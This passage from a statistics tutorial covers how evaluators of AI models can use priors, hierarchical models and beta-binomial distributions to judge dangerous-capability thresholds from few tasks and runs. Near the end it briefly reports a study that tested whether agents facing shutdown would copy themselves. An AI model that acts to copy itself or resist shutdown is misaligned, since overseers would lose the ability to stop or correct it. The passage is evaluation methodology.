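The paper suggests checking whether the 95% interval includes the threshold, but in this 20-task test the interval includes 25% for every score from 2 to 8. For those scores, whether a company must add safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must add them only when the whole interval is above 25%, an AI model has to pass at least 9 tasks to trigger them. If the company must add them unless the whole interval is below 25%, passing 2 tasks is enough.

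A better rule weighs the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the AI model is above the threshold, and suppose that missing a dangerous AI model is c times as costly as adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Adding them has the lower expected cost when c × P is greater than 1 − P, or

P > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act when P is above 50%, which here means at 5 of 20. If a miss is nine times as bad, the company should act when P is above 10%, or at 3 of 20. The 20% rule mentioned earlier for a dangerous domain treats a miss as four times as bad.

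An ordinary average with a correct error bar also shows that 3 of 20 is a close call, since the Wilson interval is 5% to 36%. The posterior adds a probability that decision-makers can weigh against the consequences of their decision. With either method, the company must state whether the threshold refers to benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

### The case for explicit priors

These probabilities depend on the prior, which critics of Bayesian methods regard as subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst states the prior openly, so others can challenge it. They add that evaluators usually have relevant knowledge from the developer's earlier AI models or from similar tests, which they would ignore by treating every success rate as equally likely. They recommend mildly informative priors, which rule out absurd values but are easy for the data to override.

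This is a reasonable position, and the threshold example shows why openness matters. Suppose the previous version of an AI model had a success rate of about 10%, and an analyst uses a prior that counts this as 20 imaginary tasks, with 2 successes and 18 failures. If the new version passes 6 of 20 tasks, the probability that its true rate is above 25% is 21% instead of 74%. A company that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could choose this prior and defend it as experience. A critic could reply that new AI models are often much better than their predecessors, and rerun the analysis with a weaker prior. With ten times as much data and the same score, 60 of 200, the probability would be 85% with the company's prior and 95% with the weaker one.

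## How the prior decides when there are few groups

A prior for a success rate matters less as an AI model attempts more tasks. A prior for the spread between domains keeps its influence longer, because each domain counts as only one observation of that spread, however many tasks it contains. With two to five domains, a very wide range of spreads fits the data, so the prior largely determines how far partial pooling moves the estimates.

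### Why a few groups reveal so little

Suppose evaluators somehow knew the exact success rate in each of k domains, in logits. If these rates are draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the observed rates have a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% confidence interval for σ is

s × √((k − 1) / χ²_high) to s × √((k − 1) / χ²_low)

Here χ²_low and χ²_high cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

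| Domains | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45s to 32s |
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s |

Real tests do worse than this, because nobody knows the domains' success rates exactly.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for linguists, shows the problem on simulated data. Three AI models grade 120 written requests from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each, for 7,200 ratings in total. The estimated variance between the models' average strictness is 0.077, with a 95% interval of 0.020 to 4.136. This corresponds to a standard deviation between 0.14 and 2.0 points on a five-point range, so the graders could be almost interchangeable, or the choice of grader could matter more than the quality of the writing.

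More ratings from the same three AI models would hardly help estimate the variance between them. Even if we knew each model's average strictness exactly, the formula above would still give an interval of about 0.021 to 3.0 for that variance. The variance between runs is estimated from thousands of ratings, and its interval is only 0.104 to 0.112.

### Maximum likelihood can put the spread at zero

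Suppose an AI model attempts each task once and passes 5 of 10 web-attack tasks and 8 of 10 cryptography tasks. Its overall success rate is 65%. If that were the true rate in both domains, the number of successes in each would have a variance of 10 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 2.275. Each observed count is 1.5 away from the expected 6.5, which gives a squared deviation of 2.25. Because this is slightly less than the variance expected from chance alone, maximum likelihood estimates σ as exactly zero.

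A spread of zero means complete pooling, so both domains get an estimate of 65% and the 30-point gap disappears. With 9 successes in cryptography instead of 8, the estimate of σ would be above zero. With the actual 8, *restricted maximum likelihood*, a common variant that allows for having estimated the mean from the same two domains, gives σ = 0.67 under the normal approximation used below. The two methods disagree so much because both values of σ fit the data almost equally well.

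The estimate of σ is often zero even when domains really differ. The next table assumes ten tasks per domain and success rates near 50%, and uses a normal approximation. With σ = 1, two domains typically differ by about 23 percentage points.

| Domains | Chance of a zero estimate if σ = 0.5 | Chance of a zero estimate if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 55% |
| 5 | 45% | 16% |
| 10 | 27% | 3% |
| 20 | 13% | under 1% |

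With two domains, zero is the most common estimate even when the AI model is much better at one than the other, so a zero estimate is no evidence that it is equally good at both.

### The same results with different spreads

A calculation with the normal approximation shows how much the estimates depend on σ:

1. Convert the success rates to logits. They are 0 for web attacks and 1.39 for cryptography, so the gap is 1.39.
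2. Find the sampling variance of each logit, 1/(np(1 − p)). This is 1/2.5 = 0.4 for web attacks and 1/1.6 = 0.625 for cryptography, so the gap has a variance of 1.025.
3. Find the variance of the true gap. Each domain's effect has a variance of σ², so the difference between two of them has a variance of 2σ².
4. Apply the shrinkage formula to the gap:

estimated gap = 1.39 × 2σ² / (2σ² + 1.025)

With σ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.02/1.045, or 0.019, and the gap shrinks to 0.03 logits. With σ = 1, the multiplier is 2/3.025, or 0.66, and the gap is 0.92 logits. The table gives the estimates as success rates, calculated with a flat prior for the mean of the two domains.

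| Spread σ | Web attacks (5 of 10) | Cryptography (8 of 10) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.0% | 63.6% | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 69.4% | 10 points |
| 1 | 54.6% | 75.0% | 20 points |
| 2 | 51.5% | 78.4% | 27 points |

A hierarchical Bayesian model lets the data update σ, but here the data do very little. They are most probable when σ is 0.67, but they are 88% as probable when σ is zero and 68% as probable when it is 2. The posterior for σ is therefore close to the prior, whatever the prior is:

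| Prior for σ | Prior median | Posterior median | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.6 points |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 14 points |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 14 points |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 15 points |

A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero, and its scale is the standard deviation of that normal. A half-Cauchy is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution centered on zero, which has heavier tails. In this example, the prior's scale matters a great deal, but its shape hardly matters. We cannot tell from the data which scale is right, because the observed gap is only about 2% more probable under the half-normal prior with scale 1 than under the one with scale 0.1.

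### The priors in HiBayES

The half-normal prior with scale 0.1 comes from the HiBayES use case on coding and reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but under this one, two domains with success rates near 50% have only about a 2% chance of differing by more than 10 percentage points. The two domains in the use case actually differed by 37 points, or 1.78 logits. The prior probability of a gap that large was less than one in a million.

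The prior had little effect on the estimates because each domain had more than a thousand questions, enough to determine the gap to within a standard error of 0.07 logits. If σ had been fixed at 0.1, the coding estimate would have moved from 47% to about 53% even with this much data. But σ had a prior, so the data could raise it to about 0.34, and the coding estimate moved by only about half a percentage point. Ten tasks per domain are too few to correct the prior in this way.

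The same statistical model contains a spread that no amount of data could determine:

μ_domain = μ_overall + σ_overall × z_overall

The mean of the two domains, μ_domain, is a single draw around μ_overall, so σ_overall is the spread of a distribution with only one observation. The prior on σ_overall, a half-normal with scale 0.5, therefore largely determines the width of the interval for μ_overall.

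The third use case puts the half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on the spread between the easy, medium and hard levels of GAIA. Around a 50% success rate, σ = 0.1 would mean that two levels typically differ by two or three percentage points. That is an oddly small difference to expect, since the levels exist because some tasks are much harder than others. With 11,650 results, the data can again override much of the prior, but an evaluator who used the same prior on a few dozen results might conclude that difficulty makes no difference.

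In UK AISI's software package, the default model for grouped data has a half-normal prior on the spread, but the documentation doesn't give its scale. It offers an exponential prior as an alternative when the half-normal is "too informative". Its sample custom model uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1, which would leave a gap of 14 points in the example above. Anyone using the default on a small test should look up the scale in the code and report it.

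### What statisticians recommend

For many years the usual prior for σ² was the *inverse-gamma* distribution, which makes the calculations easy. Analysts who wanted it to have little influence set both of its parameters to a small number ε, such as 0.001. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that this seemingly uninformative prior can produce almost complete pooling when there are few groups. As ε gets smaller, the prior puts more weight on values of σ near zero, and with few groups the data cannot rule those values out.

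Gelman recommended a uniform prior on σ itself, or, when there are few groups, a prior from the *half-t* family:

P(σ) ∝ [1 + (1/ν)(σ/A)²]^(−(ν + 1)/2)

Here A is the scale, and ν controls how quickly the probability of large values falls. The half-Cauchy has ν = 1, and the half-normal is the limit as ν goes to infinity. In the two-domain example with a flat prior on the mean, a uniform prior on σ gives no valid posterior, because the likelihood falls only in proportion to 1/σ when σ is large, and its integral over σ is therefore infinite.

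In *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, Polson and Scott (2012) argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default, at least where the analyst needs a prior whose total probability is finite. In simulations from *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings, but both families had similar coverage, and the inverse-gamma intervals were generally shorter.

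None of this determines the prior's scale. In *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, a discussion among users of the Bayesian analysis program Stan, one contributor argued that the scale should depend on the problem. Another replied that analysts should look at how much probability a prior puts on each range of values. For example, a half-normal prior with scale 1 gives a 68% probability that σ is below 1 and a 5% probability that it is above 2. That is reasonable if the spread between domains is measured in logits, but it would be absurd for a spread measured in percentage points.

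### How many groups are enough

Social scientists have debated for decades how many groups a model needs, often because they compare only a few countries. In simulations published in 2005, Cora Maas and Joop Hox found that group-level standard errors were biased with 50 or fewer groups. Daniel Stegmueller reported in 2013 that maximum likelihood could give severely biased estimates and confidence intervals with few countries, and that Bayesian methods were much more robust.

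Martin Elff and colleagues replied in 2021 that the apparent bias in the estimated effects came from simulation error and a flaw in Stegmueller's design. They agreed that the standard intervals were too narrow, and corrected them with restricted maximum likelihood and a t-distribution with suitable degrees of freedom. A similar correction gave AI model A's six tasks a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96.

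The reply is convincing for estimates of average effects and regression coefficients. An evaluator with five domains can therefore get a valid interval for the overall mean without a Bayesian model, although the interval may be very wide. But the reply does not reduce the uncertainty about the spread, σ. Partially pooled scores for individual domains depend directly on σ, so no single minimum number of groups applies to both uses.

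With fewer than about five groups, one option is to stop treating them as a sample from a larger population. Kishore suggests making the three AI graders fixed effects and limiting the conclusions to those three. In the simulated example, this raises the generalizability coefficient, a measure of how reliably the average grades rank the writers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The grades do not change, and the higher reliability applies only to them as a record of how these three graders score the writers. Kishore asks researchers to state whether their claim is about the graders they used or about AI graders in general. For domains, fixed effects mean no pooling, so the estimates stay at 50% and 80% with wide intervals.

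Adding more groups is better when it is easy to do. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings of a prompt instead of four. Adding a domain to a cybersecurity test takes far more work than adding a wording.

### Priors from earlier AI models

Another option is to learn about the groups from the results of AI models already evaluated on the same test. Luettgau and colleagues propose storing the posterior from each evaluation and using it as a prior for the next, but they have not tried this.

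Results from earlier AI models could inform the prior. If those models' success rates typically had a standard deviation of 0.8 logits across domains, a prior for σ centered near 0.8 would be easy to defend. But if nearly all of them were better at cryptography than at web attacks, the domains are not exchangeable, and the statistical model should shrink the estimated gap towards the expected gap instead of towards zero. Either prior would be too narrow if a new training method had changed the usual pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

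Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used earlier results directly, though not to set a prior for a spread. They ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions and ranked them by overall success rate, from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1. These six "anchors" divide the scale into seven intervals, and the method calculates the probability that a new AI model belongs in each. It assumes that, on each question, an AI model between two anchors has a success rate halfway between theirs. If one anchor passes a question 60% of the time and the next passes it 80%, the new AI model's rate is taken to be 70%.

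With 20 questions, the method placed each of five new AI models in its most likely interval with at least 65% probability. With ten or fewer, the highest probability fell below 50%. The method also distinguished between AI models with similar averages, because passing a question that most anchors fail counts for more than passing an easy one.

These results show that the method gives definite answers, but they don't show that the answers are right, because nobody knows the new AI models' true positions. The method also treats the anchors' success rates as almost exactly known, although each comes from ten runs. Its prior makes the probability of each interval proportional to the interval's width, so a new AI model has only an 18% prior chance of being better than o1. That would be too low for a new frontier AI model, which usually beats its predecessors.

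### Sets of priors

Analysts who cannot agree on one prior can use a set of plausible priors, an approach called *imprecise probability*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a framework based on this idea. HIP-LLM calculates a posterior for each prior and reports the lowest and highest results.

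Their simplest example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten. With a Beta(α, β) prior, the posterior mean for the probability of heads is

(3 + α) / (10 + α + β)

If α and β can each be anything from 1 to 3, the lowest mean is 4/14, or 0.29, and the highest is 6/14, or 0.43. (The paper gives the range as 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow for this set of priors.)

HIP-LLM applies the idea to success rates θ_j in related subdomains, such as Python and C++ within coding:

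θ_j ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

μ ~ Beta(a, b)

ν ~ Gamma(c, d)

The average success rate is μ, and ν determines how similar the subdomains are, so a large ν has the same effect as a small σ. The analyst gives a range for each of a, b, c and d instead of a single value. The framework pools results only within a domain because it assumes that failures in coding give no information about performance in law.

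Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues contrast their approach with HiBayES, which they say uses non-informative priors. That description is wrong for the published HiBayES use cases, where the prior for the spread between domains is very informative. However, HiBayES reports a single posterior, so readers cannot see how much the results depend on that prior.

Fitting the model under a set of priors shows how much the estimate depends on the prior but does not remove that dependence. In the two-domain example, half-normal priors with scales from 0.1 to 2 give estimated gaps from 0.6 to 19 points. Excluding scales below 0.5 raises the lower end to 8 points. The analyst must still choose which priors to include, and a very cautious choice gives a range too wide to be useful. The range also does not show which values inside it are more probable.

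### A procedure for small tests

A modest version of this approach takes three steps and needs no special framework.

**A prior predictive check should include the gap between groups.** ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide from the developers of a Python library, advises analysts to judge data simulated from the prior against their knowledge of the subject. The HiBayES package uses 1,000 draws by default. The analyst should plot the difference between domains as well as each domain's simulated scores, because the scores can look reasonable even when the domains are nearly identical in every simulation.

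**Refitting the statistical model with two or three prior scales for the spread tests how much the result depends on the prior.** The package has no built-in check for this, but one configuration file can run several statistical models on the same data. UK AISI's documentation shows how to run the half-normal and exponential versions side by side. Comparing only those two shapes could be falsely reassuring, since both gave a 14-point gap in the example above when their scales were similar. Changing the scale is a better test. GSK's *Getting Started with shrinkr* describes an R package that makes this quick by estimating each group separately and then applying different shrinkage priors to the saved estimates.

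**Analysts should report the range of results.** The table below does this for the two-domain example, using half-normal priors. The second and third columns come from the prior predictive check and show true gaps between two domains centered on a 50% success rate. The last two columns use the actual results, 5 of 10 and 8 of 10.

| Scale | Median gap before the data | 95% of gaps are below | Estimated gap | Probability that cryptography is above 70% |
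|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 point | 8 points | 0.6 points | 28% |
| 0.5 | 6 points | 37 points | 8 points | 42% |
| 1 | 13 points | 65 points | 14 points | 52% |
| 2 | 25 points | 91 points | 19 points | 59% |

Most evaluators would reject a scale of 0.1, because an AI model's success rate often differs by more than 8 points between domains. The other three are defensible. A fair report would therefore give the gap as 8 to 19 points, and the probability that the AI model's success rate in cryptography is above 70% as 42% to 59%, depending on the prior.

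This range matters if the threshold for a decision falls within it. If a company must add safeguards when the probability is above 20%, it must add them under every prior in the table. If the threshold is 50%, the answer depends on the choice of scale, and the company needs more cryptography tasks to justify either answer. With 100 tasks per domain instead of ten and the same success rates, fixed spreads from 0.5 to 2 would give gaps of 25 to 30 points instead of 10 to 27.

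## Tasks that are always passed or always failed

The spread between domains is hard to estimate because there are few of them. The spread between tasks is easier to see because it is usually very large. An AI model tends to pass a given task on every run or on none. Model A did this on four of its six tasks, and METR found the same pattern with GPT-5.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI models each attempted 99 recent programming problems five times. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, the figure would have been 6%. Each attempt was a single answer, but agents behave similarly. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, 12 AI models attempted 73 tasks three times each, and 69% of the 876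 pairings of model and task had the same outcome every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 59% of its runs. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 21% of tasks, but it did so on 43%. Qwen3.7-max had almost the same overall success rate and passed all three runs on 51% of tasks.

### How much ten runs are worth

Let p be the average success rate over all tasks, and r the correlation between two runs of the same task (the intraclass correlation ρ from earlier). Each run has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of runs has a covariance of rp(1 − p). The number of successes in n runs of a randomly chosen task therefore has the variance

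n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) r p(1 − p) = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

A binomial distribution with one success rate has variance n p(1 − p). Variation beyond that is called *overdispersion*, and the bracket, 1 + (n − 1)r, measures it. With ten runs and r = 0.5, the bracket is 5.5, so the ten runs give as much information about p as 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent runs. More runs of the same task add little, because this number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.

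A binomial model with one success rate treats a task's ten runs as independent observations. For 20 tasks with ten runs each and p = 50%, it gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, when the correct one for new tasks is 8.3. If the 20 tasks are the whole target, the model's standard error is too large. Zhou and colleagues measured both errors on 99 problems. The median correlation between runs was 0.74, and intervals that pooled all the runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

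The correlation is not always so high. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two AI models with web search 64 times on each task of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: success rate | GPT-4o: r | GPT-5: success rate | GPT-5: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 tasks) | 23% | 0.56 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 2 (86 tasks) | 23% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.75 |
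| 3 (26 tasks) | 7% | 0.30 | 44% | 0.63 |

GPT-4o's few successes on the hardest level were spread over several tasks that it usually failed. Ten runs of one task at that level gave as much information as 2.7 independent runs, compared with about 1.3 for GPT-5 on level 1. An evaluator should therefore estimate r for each AI model and test instead of reusing a value from another.

### The beta-binomial distribution

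The *beta-binomial* distribution, which Bowyer and colleagues used for small clustered samples, describes overdispersed counts by giving each task its own success rate θ:

θ ~ Beta(α, β)

y ~ Binomial(n, θ)

Averaging over the possible values of θ gives the probability of y successes in n runs:

P(y) = C(n, y) × B(α + y, β + n − y) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average success rate is p = α/(α + β), and the correlation between runs is r = 1/(α + β + 1). If α and β are both 1, all success rates are equally likely and r is 1/3. If both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0% or 100%. The table shows how this affects the results of ten runs when p is 50%.

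| Successes in ten runs | r = 0 (binomial) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 66% |
| 1–3 or 7–9 | 34% | 46% | 26% |
| 4–6 | 66% | 18% | 8% |
| Equivalent independent runs | 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Overdispersion also affects majority votes. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) examined panels of AI models that judge the same item. A binomial model predicted that the majority's error rate would keep falling as the panel grew, but in some data it stayed level. Nearly all the judges were right on some items and nearly all were wrong on others, and a larger panel does not help with an item that almost every judge gets wrong.

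### Three ways to let success rates vary

In the simplest mixed-effects model, the task effect t_j is the same for every AI model. An extra effect for each pairing of AI model i and task j allows a task to be unusually hard for one AI model only:

logit(p_ij) = a_i + t_j + u_ij, with u_ij ~ Normal(0, τ²)

A beta-binomial layer does the same job with a different distribution:

logit(p_ij) = a_i + t_j

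θ_ij ~ Beta(φp_ij, φ(1 − p_ij))

y_ij ~ Binomial(n, θ_ij)

When φ is small, the success rate θ_ij can differ greatly from the predicted p_ij. The remaining correlation between runs of the same pairing is 1/(1 + φ).

With only one AI model, the task effect, the pair effect and the beta layer all describe the same variation, so an analyst needs just one of them. The task effect and the pair effect are then identical, and the beta layer differs only in the shape of its distribution. With several AI models, the pair effect and the beta layer can still replace each other, but neither can replace the task effect, which is shared across models. Both take a new value for each AI model, so they don't capture the tendency of a hard task to be hard for all of them.

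A beta layer also needs the data as a number of successes for each pairing. If every run has its own row in the table, each row gets its own θ, and the data contain no information about φ.

Harrison (2015), in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion*, tested how well statistical models with normal effects and beta-binomial models substitute for each other. The study simulated how many eggs hatched in lizards' clutches, with a true effect of 0.6 logits for the mother's food supply. When strong overdispersion came from normal effects, the normal-effects model estimated 0.61 on average and the beta-binomial model estimated 0.30. When it came from a beta distribution, the beta-binomial model estimated 0.62 on average and the normal-effects model estimated 2.2.

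At least one of these gaps, which Harrison treats as bias, is mostly a difference in definition. With normal effects, the coefficient is the change in the log odds for a particular clutch, while in the beta-binomial model it is the change in the log odds of the average success rate over many clutches. The normal effects in the simulation had a standard deviation of 3 logits, so an effect of 0.6 for each clutch changes the log odds of the average by only about 0.3. An evaluator who switches between the two models should therefore compare predicted success rates instead of coefficients. Harrison's advice to fit both and look for disagreement is still sound, especially since the estimate of 2.2 is too large to be safe under either definition.

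### HiBayES use case 3: reasoning effort on GAIA

In the third example in the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether AI models do better on GAIA when they reason for longer. They ran o1 and o3-mini at different settings of reasoning effort, from none to high, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview without reasoning. They planned to run each of the 165 tasks ten times. The paper has 11,650 results: 4,632 for o1, 4,664 for o3-mini, 1,565 for Claude and 789 for GPT-4.5-preview, which is less than half of the 1,650 that ten runs of every task would give.

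The success rates piled up at 0% and 100%, so Luettgau and colleagues compared a beta-binomial model with two binomial ones. The beta-binomial version predicts the success rate as

logit(p) = AI model + difficulty level + γ × effort + task

The coefficient γ is the gain in logits from each step up in effort. It has a separate value for each AI model at each difficulty level. A beta layer lets the success rate for each combination of AI model, effort and task vary around the formula's prediction. The "reasoning binomial" model omits the beta layer, and the "null" model also omits the effort term.

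WAIC ranked the beta-binomial model above the other two. Luettgau and colleagues conclude from this that beta-binomial models suit agent evaluations and that reasoning effort matters.

The first conclusion is plausible, but the source of the improvement is unclear. In the paper's text, the binomial model has no separate success probability for each task, yet its equation includes a task effect. If the equation is right, a shared task effect was not enough, and some tasks were unusually easy or hard for particular AI models or settings. If the text is right, the beta layer may have done better only because it let tasks differ, which an ordinary task effect would also have done. The null model has a similar discrepancy, since it has no information on difficulty according to the text but includes a difficulty effect in its equation.

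The ranking is weak evidence for the second conclusion because the beta-binomial and null models differ in two ways. A fair test would compare two beta-binomial models, one with the effort term and one without. Comparing the two binomial models isolates the effort term but exaggerates the evidence for it, because those models treat correlated runs as independent. If r is 0.5 within each combination, ten runs count for about 5.5 times as much as they should.

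The estimates of γ are more direct evidence. For o3-mini, more effort helped on easy, medium and hard tasks, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. For o1, it helped on easy and medium tasks, but the interval for hard tasks included zero. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that high effort may be less worth its cost for o1. But GAIA has only 26 hard tasks, so the interval may be wide enough to include a useful gain as well. Since γ represents the same gain in logits for every step up in effort, it would also miss a benefit that appeared only at the highest setting. The intervals for Claude and GPT-4.5-preview included zero too, but they don't measure the effect of reasoning effort, because each of these AI models had only one setting.

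Ten runs give little information about one AI model's success rate on one task, but 165 tasks are enough to estimate how success rates vary. With only 15 tasks, the estimate would depend far more on the priors. The prior for φ has a mean of 10 and gives only a 10% probability that the remaining correlation between runs is above 0.5, so in a small test it would bias the estimate of overdispersion downwards.

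### What the comparison leaves out

A WAIC ranking depends on what the statistical model has to predict, and the GAIA data allow at least three choices:

| Left out | What the statistical model must predict |
|---|---|
| One run | Another attempt by o1 at a task it has already tried nine times |
| All runs of one combination | o1's results on a task that only other AI models, or o1 at other settings, have tried |
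| All runs of one task | Everyone's results on a new task |

Estimating a success rate for each combination helps a great deal in predicting a tenth run. For a new task, only the estimated spread of the task effects helps. An evaluator who wants to measure how accurately the model predicts results on new tasks should leave out whole tasks when fitting it.

Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, show that the choice of what to leave out depends on how the software calculates WAIC. The *conditional* version scores each result using the estimated effect of its own group, which corresponds to leaving out single observations. The *marginal* version averages over the effects a group could have, which corresponds to leaving out whole groups. Bayesian software often gives the conditional version by default.

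If each group has only one count, the conditional WAIC has no clear justification, because leaving that count out removes all the data on the group's effect. When each of AI model A's six tasks had its own success rate with a uniform prior, the marginal WAIC was −10.8. The conditional version estimates each task's rate from its five runs and then scores the same five runs, which gives −8.3. This score is better, but the predictions for new tasks are the same. In an example with eight coaching programmes for a school exam, Merkle and colleagues found a conditional WAIC of 68.7, compared with 85.5 for the marginal WAIC and 86.0 for cross-validation (on a scale where lower is better).

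The HiBayES equations give every combination of task and AI model its own θ, so the same problem could arise there. The comparison with the binomial model is fair only if the software averages over θ before scoring each count. Even then, the comparison uses task effects estimated from other results on the same task, so the ranking applies to new combinations of tasks and AI models that are already in the data.

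### Predicting 60 runs from five

The shape of the distribution matters more when an evaluator wants to predict long series of runs, such as how often an agent would succeed 60 times in a row, or at least once in 60 attempts. The plain estimate treats the observed rate on each task as the true rate. If an AI model's true rate on a task is 90%, it has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. If it does, the plain estimate puts the probability of 60 successes in a row at 100%, while the true probability is 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.2%.

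Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead estimated the distribution of success rates over all tasks. They used a mixture of one to four beta distributions:

θ ~ w₁ Beta(α₁, β₁) + … + w_H Beta(α_H, β_H)

The weights w add up to 1. The weights and shapes are fitted by maximum likelihood, and the number of distributions, H, is selected using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. A formula then gives the probability of 60 successes or 60 failures in a row.

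The data covered 104 pairs of an AI model and a benchmark, with 80 runs of every task. Tironi and colleagues gave each method a random subset of the runs, as few as five per task, and compared its predictions with estimates from all 80. The table shows the average error when predicting 60 runs from five. It averages the errors for two measures: the chance that all 60 runs succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60.

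| Tasks | Plain estimate | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions (30 tasks each) | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Five other mathematics competitions (30 to 53 tasks each) | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level science (3,600 tasks) | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The mixture typically needed 15 runs per task to get the error within three points, while the plain estimate needed 35. The gain was largest for the science questions, probably because 3,600 tasks are enough to estimate the distribution well. Using a mixture contributed little, because the criterion selected a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, including every fit to five runs of the science questions. Most of these results therefore come from the ordinary beta-binomial model.

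The baseline is weak because the plain estimate is known to be biased for long series. When the number of runs was at least the length of the series, an unbiased method that counts combinations of observed runs beat the mixture on every set of tasks, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case.

They also checked 95% intervals for 20 AI models on one competition with 30 tasks. All 60 intervals (three measures for each model), computed from five runs per task, contained the 80-run estimate. This does not show that the intervals have the right coverage for new tasks. They were 25 to 30 points wide on average because they allow for a different choice of tasks, but the 80-run estimates came from the same 30 tasks. Intervals for generalized accuracy should therefore nearly always contain the benchmark accuracy.

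Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that the 80-run reference is itself an estimate, that the method assumes runs of a task are independent given the task's success rate, and that they tested repeated runs only on reasoning benchmarks. Agents that use tools for hours may behave differently.

### Zero successes in a few runs

Predicting the results of a long series of runs is hardest when an AI model has never succeeded. Suppose it fails a dangerous task in all ten runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is below 5% when p is above 26%. Ten failures are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 26%, but without further assumptions they show little else. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. AISI's simulated network attacks cost $85 a run for two AI models, and at that price 299 runs of one task would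 cost about $25,000.

A criminal with access to the AI model could try far more than ten times. The chance of a success in the next 100 runs depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior for the success rate | Expected rate after 0 of 10 | Chance of a success in the next 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 8.3% | 90% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 70% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.9% | 21% |
| 50% chance that the task is impossible, otherwise uniform | 0.7% | 8% |

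After n failures and no successes, a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α, β + n) posterior. α determines how much probability lies close to zero, and the analyst can't learn its right value from failures alone, however many there are. Tironi and colleagues show that the probability of no success in k runs is roughly proportional to k^(−α) when k is large. Halving that probability takes four times as many runs if α = 0.5 and about 1,000 times as many if α = 0.1.

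A hierarchical model can estimate α from other tasks, including some that the AI model passes. This helps if the dangerous task is exchangeable with them, which is doubtful if it is the hardest in the test. The estimate also depends on the assumed family of distributions. For example, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution and a normal distribution in logits with a standard deviation of 2.67 both give an average success rate of 50% and a correlation between runs of 0.5. They also predict almost the same share of tasks with no success in ten runs, 17.6% and 17.0%, so a test of ordinary size could not distinguish them. But 0.6% of tasks have a success rate below 1 in 10,000 under the beta distribution, compared with 0.03% under the normal one. After ten failures on a task, the probability that the next 1,000 runs all fail is 10% under the beta distribution and 3% under the normal one.

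The problem is worse when an AI model fails every run of every task. Suppose it fails 20 dangerous tasks ten times each. If all 200 runs are independent, the 95% upper limit for its average success rate on such tasks is 1.5%. The limit rises to 5% with a beta-binomial distribution and r = 0.5, and to 14% if every task is all-or-nothing. The results contain no information about r because they do not vary, so evaluators have to take r from other tests or report the most cautious limit.

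When a model fails a task in every run, recording how far each run got can help show where it fails. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether agents facing shutdown would copy themselves, and scored several stages of the process. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B both had a replication rate of 0%. The 70B model completed the first two stages in every run but never replicated, so its 0% is evidence about the replication step. The 8B model never passed the first stage, so its runs provide no evidence about whether it could replicate after completing the first two.

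## Comparing AI models on the same tasks

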